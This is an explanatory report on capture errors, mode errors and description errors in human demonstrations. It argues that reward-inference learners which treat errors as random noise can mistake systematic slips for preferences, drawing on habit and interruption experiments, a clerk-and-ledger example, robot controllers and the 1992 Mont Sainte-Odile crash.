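# Capture errors and mode errors in human demonstrations, and why random-noise models misread them

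## Slips, demonstrations and what a learner tries to infer

Learning from demonstration programs a machine by example. A person carries out a task, a recording captures what the person saw and did, and a program (the learner) uses the recording to estimate what the person wanted. That estimate then guides the machine when it does the task itself, often in circumstances that no demonstration covered. The method relies on a link between what people want and what they do, which errors weaken. Psychologists have collected and sorted human errors for more than a century, and they have found that many errors recur in recognisable circumstances and forms. Most learners nevertheless treat errors as random noise. Because an error that keeps recurring in the same place does not look random, a learner may infer that the demonstrator wanted it.

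### Slips, lapses and mistakes

A slip is an action that a person did not intend, made while carrying out a sound intention, such as switching on the kettle when they meant to make toast. A lapse is an omission through forgetting, such as going out to post a letter and leaving it on the hall table. Someone who crosses town on a Sunday to a shop they wrongly believe is open has made a mistake, because they did what they intended but acted on a false belief.

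The psychologist James Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors in much this way. If a person meant to do something but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the planning was probably at fault, and the error is a mistake. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981), which examined roughly 1,000 incidents, gives an older and narrower definition. It defines a slip as any action that was not what the person intended, and excludes errors in setting goals or making decisions. Norman's later paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* adds that in a slip the intention itself was proper.

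All of these definitions depend on what happens in a person's mind. In Reason's examples, a physician who prescribes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 by accident has made a slip, while one who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake. Either could leave the same wrong number on the same form. Norman dealt with this problem by collecting only slips that the person or an observer had written down immediately, with as full a record as possible of what the person had been thinking. A learner that has only recordings of behaviour lacks that record. Even investigators who can interview the people involved sometimes can't classify an error. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that some errors are difficult to place in a single category.

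The HSE also distinguishes violations, in which a person knowingly departs from a procedure, usually to get the job done efficiently. A violation may look just like a slip on a recording, but it is evidence of something the person wants, such as speed, while a slip is poor evidence of what they want.

Recording only experts would not avoid the problem, because people make slips while carrying out procedures they know well enough to perform without close attention. Reason calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled, and according to the HSE, training does not eliminate slips. Calvin University's *Safety*, a course reading on interface design, puts the chance of an error at each step of a learned procedure at 1 to 5 per cent, but says the figure depends heavily on context. Experts make fewer mistakes, in the sense defined above, so slips may well account for a larger share of the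 errors in their demonstrations.

Three kinds of slip matter most here. In a capture error, a person intends one routine but carries out a similar, more familiar one. In a mode error, the person's action suits the state they think a device is in, but not its actual state. In a description error, the person performs the intended action on the wrong object or control because it resembles the right one.

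### Random and systematic errors

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. *Using constant error and variable error*, by Schmidt, Lee and colleagues, reprints an illustration of this from Alphonse Chapanis, who compared two riflemen in 1951. Rifleman A scatters his shots all round the bullseye, while rifleman B puts his in a tight group well off to one side. Chapanis judged B the better shot because a small adjustment to the sights would bring all his shots to the centre, while no adjustment would help A.

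That verdict depends on seeing the target. Suppose an observer sees only the bullet holes and has to guess where the bullseye was. The middle of A's scatter is a good guess, but the middle of B's group is a bad one, and the observer will feel sure of it because the group is so tight. A learner that watches demonstrations has the same problem, because it sees what people did and has to infer what they were trying to do.

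Measurement science has standard terms for the two patterns. The international vocabulary published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats a measurement. Random error is the component that varies unpredictably, and its average is generally assumed to be zero.

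Human action needs a different definition because a person at a menu picks an option and does not produce a number that is too high or too low. The slip rate is the probability of a given kind of slip in a given situation. A slip is random if its rate is the same in every situation and every wrong option is equally likely. It is systematic if its rate varies with identifiable features of the situation, or if some wrong options are more likely than others. A slip that happens half the time in one setting and almost never elsewhere is systematic, even though nobody can predict whether it will happen on a given occasion.

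There is good evidence that real slips meet this definition. Reason describes British studies of trains that passed a signal at danger. A very large share of the incidents occurred at a relatively small number of signals, which suggests that the signals' location and visibility mattered more than a few careless drivers. One of Norman's own slips of the tongue illustrates direction. While leading a discussion on the representation of knowledge, he said "reputation" instead of "representation". The two words begin and end alike and are the same part of speech, so the substitution is unlikely to have been random.

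The best controlled evidence concerns interruptions. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven steps in the order spelled out by the word UNRAVEL. Each step called for a two-way choice about a figure on the screen, such as whether a character was red or yellow. About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a few characters into it before going on. Interruptions that averaged 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which students resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled it. The effect was confined to the first step after the interruption, and students landed on steps close to the correct one more often than on distant ones. Students who resumed at the right step were no more likely than usual to give the wrong answer there, so a slip rate has to refer to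 a kind of slip as well as to a situation.

A person's error rate in a given situation isn't necessarily constant either. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) interrupted some groups in 25 per cent of their tasks and others in 75 per cent. Both of the 75 per cent groups resumed their tasks faster and more accurately than the group with the fewest interruptions, apparently because they had come to expect interruptions.

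### From behaviour to reward

To specify what a learner infers, researchers describe the task in a few standard terms, illustrated here by a driver choosing a route. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the junction the driver has reached and the traffic there. An *action* is something the driver can do in that state, such as turning left. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes the driver's behaviour. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step; for example, delay might lower the number and scenery might raise it. Researchers usually assume that the driver wants the highest total reward over the whole trip, and so may accept a dull road now to reach a quick one later.

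Reward inference estimates a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary planning, which starts from the reward function and looks for a good policy. Its main form is inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of is a study of Google Maps. Its developers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

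A designer could skip the reward function and train a machine to copy the policy directly, which is called imitation learning. A reward function has the advantage of carrying over to situations outside the demonstrations, such as a new road, but a misread slip carries over too. A machine that copies behaviour will reproduce a slip about as often as the person made it, while one that has mistaken the slip for a goal will pursue it deliberately, possibly in places where the person would never have slipped. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's true intentions if the designer only wants good imitation, but it must if the designer wants to know the person's preferences.

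No reward function follows from behaviour alone. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction. If drivers always take the best road, left was best. If they take the best road most of the time, left was probably best. If this driver misread the sign, the destination may well lie to the right. The recording is identical in all three cases, and what changes the conclusion is the assumption about how a person's wants produce the person's actions. That assumption is the *demonstrator model*, and every method of reward inference has one, whether or not its designers spell it out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it the planner, and they prove that with no restriction on the planner any reward function whatever is compatible with any behaviour. (There is a milder ambiguity even when the demonstrator never errs, since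 several reward functions can recommend the same actions. Adding a constant to every reward, for instance, leaves a driver's preferences among policies as they were.)

Most designers choose from a few models of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate name three common ones: the person always acts optimally; the person is more likely to choose an action the more valuable it is (the Boltzmann-rational model); or the person balances reward against keeping choices as random as possible, which leads to a similar pattern of behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes the usual assumption as optimal behaviour plus decision noise. In the Boltzmann-rational model, people err more often when the options are close in value, but nothing other than value affects the error rate. The model therefore cannot represent a distraction that changes what people do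 without changing what they want.

Skalse and Abate call a demonstrator model misspecified when it differs from the way the person actually acts. They doubt that anyone will build a fully accurate one, except perhaps in narrow domains, so it is important to know which differences spoil the inference. Several groups have tried to reduce misspecification by learning people's particular shortcomings from data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists some of this work and notes that all of it treats the person's policy as fixed over time. That assumption is a limitation for slips that come from habit, because old habits fade as new ones form.

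### The clerk and the two ledgers

This report uses one invented example throughout. A clerk makes 20 recordings of posting an invoice, and a learner must infer from them how the firm wants the job done. The firm has switched to a new ledger after years of using another, and a menu during the task offers both. In 7 of the recordings, the phone rings just before the menu appears.

| | Clerk picks old ledger | Clerk picks new ledger | Recordings |
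|---|---|---|---|
| Phone rings just before the menu | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Phone does not ring | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| All recordings | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The clerk also makes 400 other two-way choices in which the invoice determines the right answer, and gets 8 wrong. This 2 per cent error rate is within the range that Calvin University gives for learned procedures.

The clerk intends to use the new ledger every time. All 6 picks of the old one are slips, and they are systematic because their rate depends on the phone. With only two ledgers, a wrong pick can only be the old one, so the direction of the error adds no information. The clerk's circumstances are those Reason lists as promoting absent-minded errors: a routine task in familiar surroundings, a distraction at the moment of choice, and a recent change. The rate of six slips in seven is deliberately high to make the pattern easy to see. The interruption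 experiments measured people losing their place in a sequence. They make it plausible that a ringing phone raises the slip rate, but they don't provide a rate for choosing the wrong ledger.

The learner has the recordings but not the clerk's intentions, and its designer decides whether the state includes the phone's ring. The same 20 recordings could have come from a different clerk who opened the old ledger on purpose whenever the phone rang, because callers tend to ask about past invoices.

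## Capture errors: a familiar routine replaces the intended one

In 1890 William James described very absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to dress for dinner, but take off one garment after another and finally get into bed, because the same first few movements usually lead to bed at a later hour. Norman calls this the classic example of a capture error, which he defines as a routine the person has performed more often, or learned better, taking over from the similar one they intended.

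In another of Norman's examples, a person who had recently played cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went on from ten to jack, queen and king. In one of Reason's, a man on his way to get the car out stopped in the back porch and put on his boots and gardening jacket. Johnson (2020), in *Designing with the Mind in Mind*, describes someone who closes a document after an hour's editing and, when a box asks whether to close it without saving, clicks Yes without thinking.

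Each of these people correctly carried out a routine that would have served a different purpose, so a learner could easily mistake the error for a deliberate choice.

### Norman's schema account

Norman explains slips with what he calls an activation-trigger-schema system. A schema is an organised unit of memory that can control an action, such as braking or following a route. Schemas form a hierarchy. The parent schema at the top corresponds to the intention, such as driving home, and activates child schemas for the parts of the task. A skilled person only has to select the parent schema, and the child schemas then run largely by themselves, except at critical choice points.

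Each schema has a level of activation and a set of trigger conditions, which describe when it should act. It takes control when it is active enough and the situation matches its conditions well enough. Norman assumes that these two requirements trade off, so a very active schema can take control even when the match is rather poor. He needs this assumption because many of the slips he collected could not happen if schemas required an exact match.

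He applies the theory to a drive of his own, from the university to a fish store. The route is almost identical to his route home, so he remembers it as the home route plus a deviation. For the deviation, he has to set up a new schema that is triggered at a particular place on the road. The schemas for the home route control the driving while he talks to a passenger or thinks about other things. If the new schema is active enough when he reaches the critical place, he turns off. If its activation has faded by then, he continues along the home route and finds himself "home, fishless".

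James's diner goes wrong in a slightly different way. The bedroom and the first few garments match the start of his bedtime routine, though the hour does not, and a partial match can be enough to activate the parent schema of a strong habit. So capture can happen because the intended schema is too weak or because the habitual one is too easily activated. In both stories, the two routines share a series of steps, and the error occurs where they diverge.

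The clerk with the two ledgers fits this pattern. The steps up to the menu are the same for both ledgers, but at the menu the clerk must depart from the familiar routine to use the new ledger.

Norman described his theory as preliminary, and he put no numbers on activation or on how fast it fades. The theory indicates where capture should occur but not how often. The explanation also becomes circular if the only evidence that a habit was strong is that it captured someone. To avoid this, a researcher has to measure or control practice separately from the slips.

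### Slips that resemble capture

An unwanted schema also becomes active in two other kinds of slip. Norman calls a slip data-driven when something in the surroundings obviously caused it. One person stood in front of a room, meaning to phone the department secretary and report the room number, but dialled the room number instead of the secretary's. In an associative slip, the intended action brings up something linked to it in memory, and the two need not resemble each other as sequences. Norman quotes a speaker who had lived near the Lick observatory for years and named it while thinking of, and even picturing, the one at Palomar.

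To predict a capture error, a learner would need to know what the person has practised, because the error is the next step of a practised routine. To predict a data-driven slip, it would need a record of what the person could see and hear.

Norman says that many slips can be classified in more than one way. He lists under mode errors the person who picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in", then adds that capture could also explain it. The fish-store trip, which he describes before defining capture, would also fit two other entries in his table: an intention that loses its activation, and a schema that is never carried out because a competing one preempts it. He thinks most slips have several causes. This is a bigger problem for a psychologist who wants tidy categories than for the designer of a demonstrator model, because the model has to give the wrong action the right probability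 and can do so without settling on a single cause.

### Slips in everyday life

Reason asked people to record their slips in diaries. In 1979 he wrote that a routine seems to intrude partly because the person has often and recently carried it out with success, and that it intrudes most when the person's mind is busy with something else. *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* reports a replication in which 189 volunteers kept diaries for a week and recorded an average of 6.4 slips each. The number varied widely between people (standard deviation 4.9), but those who felt more stressed did not record more slips.

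These totals cover action slips of every kind, but only the ones that people noticed. Norman declined to publish percentages from his own collection because observers are selective in what they write down. Diaries also leave out the times a person could have slipped but didn't, so nobody can calculate a slip rate from them.

According to AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study*, researchers sent 105 people in the UK and Australia six prompts a day for a week, asking what they were doing and whether habit had triggered it. Habit had triggered 65 per cent of the behaviours. If people start most of what they do from habit yet notice only about one slip a day, their habits must usually agree with their intentions, and capture can occur only when the two conflict.

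### Devaluation and the missing habits

Experimenters create that conflict by training a habit and then changing what the subject wants. The standard method is outcome devaluation, and *Action Slips in Food Choices* describes a version with rats. The rats received either moderate or extensive training in pressing a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then made sucrose unattractive to some of them. In the final test the lever produced no pellets, so the rats had to rely on what they had already learned. Moderately trained rats pressed less if sucrose had lost its value for them, but this loss made no significant difference after extensive training. Psychologists identify habits by this insensitivity to the outcome's value.

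The slips-of-action test of Sanne de Wit and colleagues looks for capture errors in people. In the version used in *Impaired Formation and Expression of Goal-Directed and Habitual Control in Parkinson’s Disease*, participants first learn how to respond to six boxes, each with one fruit pictured on the outside and another inside. Each test block opens with a five-second display of the six inside fruits, two of them crossed out. A participant now loses points for responding to a box that holds a crossed-out fruit. The closed boxes then appear one at a time for two seconds each, with no feedback, for a total of 144 presentations over six blocks. A response to a box that holds a crossed-out fruit is usually interpreted as a practised response triggered by the picture on the outside.

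However, a participant who has forgotten what is in the box would respond in the same way, and that would be a mistake, not a slip. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026), participants knew 93 per cent of the links between pictures and outcomes on the first day of a devaluation experiment but only 79 per cent after six days of training, and those who knew fewer tended to look more habitual. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) warns that if the devaluation is weak, goal-directed actions can look like habits. Both problems would also affect any attempt to use devaluation to separate a habit from a preference.

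A more serious problem is that extra training often has no effect. If practice creates habits, people who train for longer should respond more often for worthless outcomes, as the rats did. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to induce habits. Rafei and colleagues list further failures by other groups, and some trouble reproducing the effect in rodents.

Some psychologists conclude that apparent habits are often goal-directed actions based on outdated information. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2022) argue instead that cues such as a place, a time of day or the previous action in a sequence trigger habits directly, without an active goal. Their evidence comes from animal learning, neuroscience and the prediction of everyday behaviour. For reward inference, the dispute is partly about which errors count as false beliefs and which as slips, but on either view the person's action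 is a poor guide to what they currently want.

### Habits under time pressure

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) proposed that people in these experiments do form habits but correct them before responding. On their account, seeing a familiar stimulus prepares the habitual response but doesn't necessarily trigger it. A slower, goal-directed process then replaces it with the correct one. If people have plenty of time to respond, the experimenter will see only the corrected response.

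To test this, they had 22 people learn which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. Each person did this twice with different symbols, once with 4,000 practice trials over four days and once with only enough practice to get the answers right. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, four days of practice made no detectable difference to how quickly people learned the new arrangement, so by that measure they had formed no habit. They needed 44 trials on average after the four days, compared with 40 after minimal practice.

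The next test controlled when participants responded. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key in time with the fourth. The symbol appeared between 0 and 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, people guessed. Between about 300 and 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days pressed the old key more often than chance, and with more time they mostly pressed the new one. In the first 300 milliseconds after an accurate response became possible, the rate of old-key errors was 25 percentage points higher after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference was 7 percentage points.

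Hardwick and colleagues fitted a simple model to these results. The old and new responses each become ready at a random time after the symbol appears, the new one usually later. The person makes whichever response is in place when they move. Ignoring guesses, the probability of a habitual error at a given moment is therefore the probability that the old response is ready, multiplied by the probability that the new one is not. This product is small at very short preparation times, rises to a peak and falls again, much as the errors did.

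Another 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. Their rate of habitual errors under time pressure was a further 10 points higher in the early window. They also made more of these errors when they had no time limit, and needed 76 trials to learn the new arrangement. One explanation, based on the model, is that practice had made the old response ready sooner, not that it had made the habit stronger. This left a longer interval before the new response could replace the old one. The 20-day group also tended to answer quickly even without a deadline, as they had during practice.

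Hardwick and colleagues found that people who had practised for four days were still more prone to habitual errors when they had 900 to 1,200 milliseconds to prepare. Later summaries sometimes overstate how fully extra time prevents these errors. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, for example, describes the result as showing no difference between the groups beyond 600 milliseconds.

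Rafei and colleagues tested whether time pressure would also make the older devaluation test work. Two groups completed the same six days of training, 1,440 trials in all, choosing a phone or a bicycle in response to each of four coloured buildings. One group of 29 then had to stop responding to buildings whose outcome had lost its value, while the other group of 28 had to switch responses for two of the buildings. Both groups did this to a beat that left them between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

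The group that had to switch behaved much like Hardwick's participants. With under half a second to prepare, they were right on 89 per cent of trials with unchanged buildings but only 64 per cent with changed ones, and their habitual errors fell by 19 percentage points in the next time band. In the devaluation group, presses for worthless outcomes rose slightly with more preparation time, largely because two people apparently did the opposite of the instructions. After Rafei and colleagues corrected for a general tendency to hold back, habitual responding fell with preparation time, but far less steeply than in the group that had to switch.

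A 2025 study by Du and Haith, which Rafei and colleagues discuss, also found much stronger signs of habit when people had to switch responses than when they had to withhold one. Extra practice affected withholding only for associations people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

Capture errors are closer to the switching task, because the fish-store driver has to do something different from usual at the critical place on the road, and doing nothing would not help. Many of the laboratory studies that failed to induce habits tested whether people could refrain from acting, so they are weaker evidence against capture than they first appear. The switching results also have gaps. Rafei and colleagues point out that with only two possible responses they could not fully separate habitual slips from random errors, and they had no group with minimal training for comparison.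 The time pressure is also unlike everyday driving, where people do not have to decide where to go within half a second. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that latent habits can also emerge when another task or stress takes up a person's attention, which is closer to the everyday cases.

### Interruptions and the dispute over mechanism

Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested the effect of distraction by having 22 students make instant coffee, 50 cups in each one-hour session. They added the coffee first, then cream and sugar in an order they were supposed to vary. On 80 per cent of the cups, the experimenter called out "Freeze!" and held up a subtraction problem about money, which the student had to solve before going on. Half of these interruptions came in the middle of adding an ingredient, just after the student had poured it in. The others came at the end, as the student finished stirring and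 was about to choose what to do next.

The experimenters counted wrong choices at the points where one part of the task ended and the next began, such as reaching for the sugar a second time or finishing without it. They included reaches that the student began and then abandoned. Students made no such errors on the 270 uninterrupted cups. The error rate was 4.0 per cent after interruptions in the middle of a step and 0.9 per cent after interruptions at the end of one.

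Norman's and Reason's theories predict the reverse. Both hold that a person has to make a deliberate check at a decision point, so a distraction just before the decision should do the most harm. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice based a computer model on these ideas in 2000. In their model, units that stand for schemas, such as adding sugar, compete for control. A gate admits a schema only if its preconditions hold and its goal is still unmet, but random disturbance can override the gate. Botvinick and Bylsma argue that the model does not clearly explain why a disturbance halfway through one step should cause an error at the start of the next. Cooper and Shallice could let the disturbance corrupt the record of completed goals, but they would need further changes to explain why a disturbance does more harm in the middle of a step than at the end.

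Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, had predicted the result with a model that contains no schemas. The model is a recurrent neural network that produces each action from what it currently perceives and its own internal state from the previous moment, which carries the memory of what has happened so far. While someone is pouring cream, the next movement is the same whether or not the sugar has gone in, so the network represents the two histories in nearly the same way, and a small disturbance can turn one into the other. Near the decision that depends on the sugar, the network represents them very differently and is harder to disturb. Mild disturbance causes errors like everyday slips, and severe disturbance makes the network's behaviour disorganised, which Botvinick and Plaut intended as a model of patients with brain damage.

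The coffee experiment favours the recurrent network, but it produced only 23 errors. Eleven of the 13 sessions with errors had a higher error rate after mid-step interruptions. Botvinick and Bylsma ask for replications with other tasks. They also accept that checking still plays some part, since students caught a few of the wrong reaches before completing them.

Strictly speaking, these were not capture errors either. The students put cream first about as often as sugar, so there was no dominant routine to take over. They lost their place, much as the students in Altmann and colleagues' study did with a seven-step sequence. The coffee study also shows that the harmful distraction can come well before the visible error. If the same holds for capture, a phone call halfway along the shared road could make a driver miss the turning after the call has ended and the driver is paying attention again.

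It also casts some doubt on the example of the clerk, whose phone rings just before the menu appears, because interruptions at that point did the least harm to the people making coffee. A learner that recorded only what happened at the moment of choice might miss the distractions that matter most.

### What makes capture more likely

The best recent evidence on practice comes from *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026). Sixty people pressed keys to match targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, which the experimenters did not mention. Occasionally two targets appeared at once, and participants had to choose the one more likely to give a reward. One gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the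 other 20 per cent, and participants knew which positions were better. In the repeating blocks, one of the two targets always continued the sequence.

Overall, people chose the better target 85 per cent of the time. Compared with the random blocks, they chose it more often when it continued the sequence and less often when the worse target did. People who had speeded up more on the repeating sequence also tended to show a larger difference between these two conditions (a correlation of 0.65). This partly answers the worry about circularity, because the researchers measured the habit on one set of trials and its effect on choices on another.

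Wagner and colleagues then compared several models of the choices. In the better ones, a key's habitual pull depended on the share of times the person had pressed it after the same two preceding keys. Models that left out this repetition count fitted worse. So the pull of a routine grows with practice and depends on the steps that lead up to the choice. Hardwick and colleagues, by contrast, could account for their data with a habit that is either present or absent and only becomes faster, though they found it hard to distinguish this from a habit that grows stronger with practice.

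There is less evidence on recency. Reason inferred its influence from diaries, and Norman's card player illustrates it, but Wagner and colleagues gave old and recent repetitions equal weight in their count. These experiments were too short to show whether a routine stops causing capture errors after a month or a year without use.

There is strong support for the claim that capture depends on shared steps, but only weak support for the claim that more shared steps make it more likely. The schema account requires an overlap, Wood and colleagues list earlier actions among the cues that set off habits, and Johnson advises software designers to give different operations no steps in common. But none of the experiments above varied the length of the overlap, so they can't establish whether ten shared steps make capture more likely than two. Perhaps only the last two or three steps before the choice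 matter.

Attention and time both affect whether the person corrects the habit before acting on it. Their effects probably depend on practice, since a practiced response is ready sooner and the person has more time to act on it before correcting it. The effects can also change during a single session. In the coffee experiment, 17 of the 23 errors came in the first half, perhaps because the students learned to cope with being stopped.

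People also differ in how they handle the conflict. Wagner and colleagues found substantial evidence in 30 of their 60 participants that the habit's pull changed when it opposed the better choice, in most cases apparently because the person held it back. For 7 participants, the evidence favoured a constant pull. A single slip rate for everyone would misdescribe both groups.

A designer who wanted to predict the clerk's slips could get the shared steps, the interruptions and the time before each click from the recordings, if the recordings start early enough. The designer would need another source, such as the firm's logs, for the clerk's years of practice with the old ledger and the date it was last properly used.

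## Mode errors and description errors: the right action for the wrong situation or object

In a capture error, the person forms the right intention, but a more familiar routine displaces it. Norman places mode errors and description errors earlier in the process, among slips that come from a fault in forming the intention. A mode error begins when the person misclassifies the situation, and a description error begins when the intention doesn't specify the object fully enough to distinguish it from others. Neither needs a strong habit, so counting past repetitions, which helps to predict capture errors, may be of little use here.

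This classification seems to contradict the definition of a slip, which requires a sound intention, but Norman avoids the contradiction by leaving out errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems. The remaining errors arise between the goal and the movement. Someone who wants to add a word to a document has a sound goal but still has to choose the right keys, which depend on the state of the machine. In a mode error, Norman says, the person intends and acts properly and errs only in reading the situation.

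### The action fits the believed mode

A mode is a state of a device that changes what the user's actions do. Many early text editors had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands, so the same key could add a letter or carry out an instruction. Norman describes an experimental editor in which anyone who tried to type the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode would delete the entire manuscript and then lose the ability to undo the deletion. The person typed the intended word correctly, and the same four keystrokes would have worked in text mode.

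Let *g* be the person's goal, *m* the device's actual mode, and *b* the mode the person believes it is in. Let *a*(*g*, *m*) be the action a competent person would take to reach goal *g* in mode *m*. In a mode error, the person does *a*(*g*, *b*) instead of *a*(*g*, *m*). The action is still good evidence about the goal, but only if it is interpreted in mode *b*. In the actual mode, the keystrokes delete a manuscript and the means of recovering it, so a learner that interprets them in that mode may infer that the person wanted the manuscript gone.

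A person who mistakes one mode for another makes no visible error when both modes call for the same action. The number of mode errors in a recording is therefore lower than the number of times the person was wrong about the mode.

Most of the mode errors in Norman's collection involve computers. People typed one program's end-of-text symbol in other programs that did not need it, or tried to delete a file with the editor's command for deleting a line. One person tried to push back the carriage of a typewriter that had no movable carriage. Another, sitting down to write, reached up to remove glasses they were not wearing. Each action would have been correct on another machine or occasion.

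### Keeping track of the mode

In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (1992), Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton tested whether people make fewer mode errors when they can see or feel which mode they are in. They used a simplified version of vi, a text editor known for mode errors. The keys h, j, k and l move the cursor in navigation mode and type letters in insert mode. Participants had to insert the string "errorerror" after each of 75 capitalized words in a text. The odd string made it easy to tell attempts at typing from attempts at navigation. Every few seconds a second computer beeped, and the participant had to turn to it and click on a number.

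Twelve experienced vi users and twelve novices did this in four conditions. They switched modes either with the keyboard, pressing one key to enter insert mode and another to leave it, or by holding down a foot pedal while they inserted text. With each method, the screen either turned dark pink during insert mode or stayed white.

Both the pedal and the pink screen significantly reduced mode errors. The method of switching (pedal or keyboard) had the larger effect, accounting for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in the number of errors, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for the pink screen. For the experts, the pink screen reduced errors with the keyboard but gave no further reduction with the pedal. People using the pedal also went back to editing sooner after a beep. The pink screen made no difference to this delay, which Sellen and colleagues take as a sign of confusion about the mode. They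 caution that a more insistent visual signal, such as a flashing screen, might have done better.

A second experiment, with 15 experts, tested whether the benefit came from using the foot or from having to hold the mode on. It compared the keyboard, the original pedal, which people held down, and a latching pedal, which turned insert mode on with one press and off with another. The original pedal produced significantly fewer errors than either alternative. Sellen and colleagues conclude that people keep better track of a mode when they have to maintain it themselves. By the same reasoning, a Caps Lock key should cause more errors than a Shift key.

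The latching pedal did better than the keyboard when the experimenters counted unnecessary presses of Escape as mode errors, but the two did not differ when they left those presses out. Escape leaves insert mode, and experts using the keyboard often pressed it when they had already left. They may have believed they were still in insert mode, which would be a mode error. They may also have been unsure and pressed it as a precaution, since an extra Escape in vi takes one keystroke and only causes a beep. Sellen and colleagues think precaution is more likely, because few people other than experts did this.

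The pedals also produced another kind of error that looked just like a mode error. Sometimes a participant knew the mode but mistimed hand and foot, typing the first letter of the string a fraction of a second before the pedal went down. The experimenters classified an error as this kind if the pedal moved within 200 milliseconds of the stray keystroke. A learner would need recordings with equally precise timing to make the same distinction.

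The experts made more mode errors on average than the novices, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Sellen and colleagues suggest that experts can tolerate more errors because they recover from them easily, whereas novices have to be careful. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. If it is right, people make more errors when errors are easier to recover from.

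### Held buttons on a robot controller

People often demonstrate tasks to robots through a device with modes. In *Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation at Zero Added Cost*, Honerkamp, Mahesheka and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of steering robots that have an arm mounted on a moving base. The standard controller for one of these robots is a games joystick with too few buttons for all the robot's movements. Operators therefore hold down one of two shoulder buttons to switch between the arm and the base, which changes what the other buttons do. Honerkamp and colleagues found that operators risk confusing the buttons as a result, but did not count how often this happened.

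Their alternative needs fewer buttons because a trained program moves the base. An operator with several hours' practice tried both controllers on four tasks, five times each. With the standard controller, all 20 attempts succeeded, in an average of 59 seconds. With the alternative, 19 succeeded, and the successful attempts took an average of 46 seconds. Moving the arm and base together probably explains much of the difference in speed. The standard controller's perfect success rate matters more for reward inference. If the operator did confuse buttons, those attempts still succeeded, so a designer who discarded only failed demonstrations would keep every wrong press.

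This finding need not conflict with the pedal experiments, although the operator holds the mode in place in both. The pedal was held down with a foot, which left both hands free to type. On the joystick, the same hands hold the shoulder button and press the others, and the operator has to tell two shoulder buttons apart. An operator may also know which mode is on but forget what a button does in it, and holding a button down would not prevent that.

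### The descent towards Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) centres on the crew's descent, which began at the right place but at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. The crew did not correct the rate in the minute before the crash.

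The autopilot could control a descent in two modes. In one, the pilot set a vertical speed in feet per minute, and in the other, an angle in degrees. The two modes shared a knob and a display window, which showed 3,300 feet per minute as 33 and 3.3 degrees as 3.3. The digits were three times the size of the letters that indicated the mode. To change modes, the pilot had to press a separate button some distance from the knob.

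In his briefing, the captain correctly worked out that the approach required an angle of 3.3 degrees. If he later set that value believing the autopilot was in angle mode, when it was in speed mode, the aircraft would have descended just as it did.

Several circumstances made it easy for him to lose track of the mode. The crew changed their planned approach late. The controller then directed them by compass headings, and the investigators think the captain may have delayed switching to angle mode because speed mode made those headings easier to follow. The last turn was too tight, and when the descent began, both pilots were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway and preparing it for landing. The captain had 162 hours' experience of the A320 and the co-pilot had 61, and Air Inter's pilots seldom flew the kind of approach that used angle mode.

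The investigators could not be certain of the cause. They kept several explanations, all of which assume that the autopilot was in speed mode. They gave a single rating to the two in which the crew held a false belief.

| Explanation | Mode the crew believed was on | Investigators' rating |
|---|---|---|
| The crew forgot to change modes, or forgot which modes went together, and set 3.3 degrees | Angle | Quite probable |
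| The crew tried to change modes but pressed an identical button, then set 3.3 degrees | Angle | Quite probable |
| The crew meant to stay in speed mode but mechanically set the figure from the briefing | Speed | Quite probable |
| The mode button failed, or the panel passed on the wrong value | Angle or speed, depending on the fault | Very improbable |

Later accounts can make the case for a mode error sound stronger than this. *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, says the investigators thought it highly probable that the crew had selected the wrong mode. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism also rates a slip in which the crew knew the mode as "quite probable". That slip would have produced the same "33" in the window and the same flight path as a mode error.

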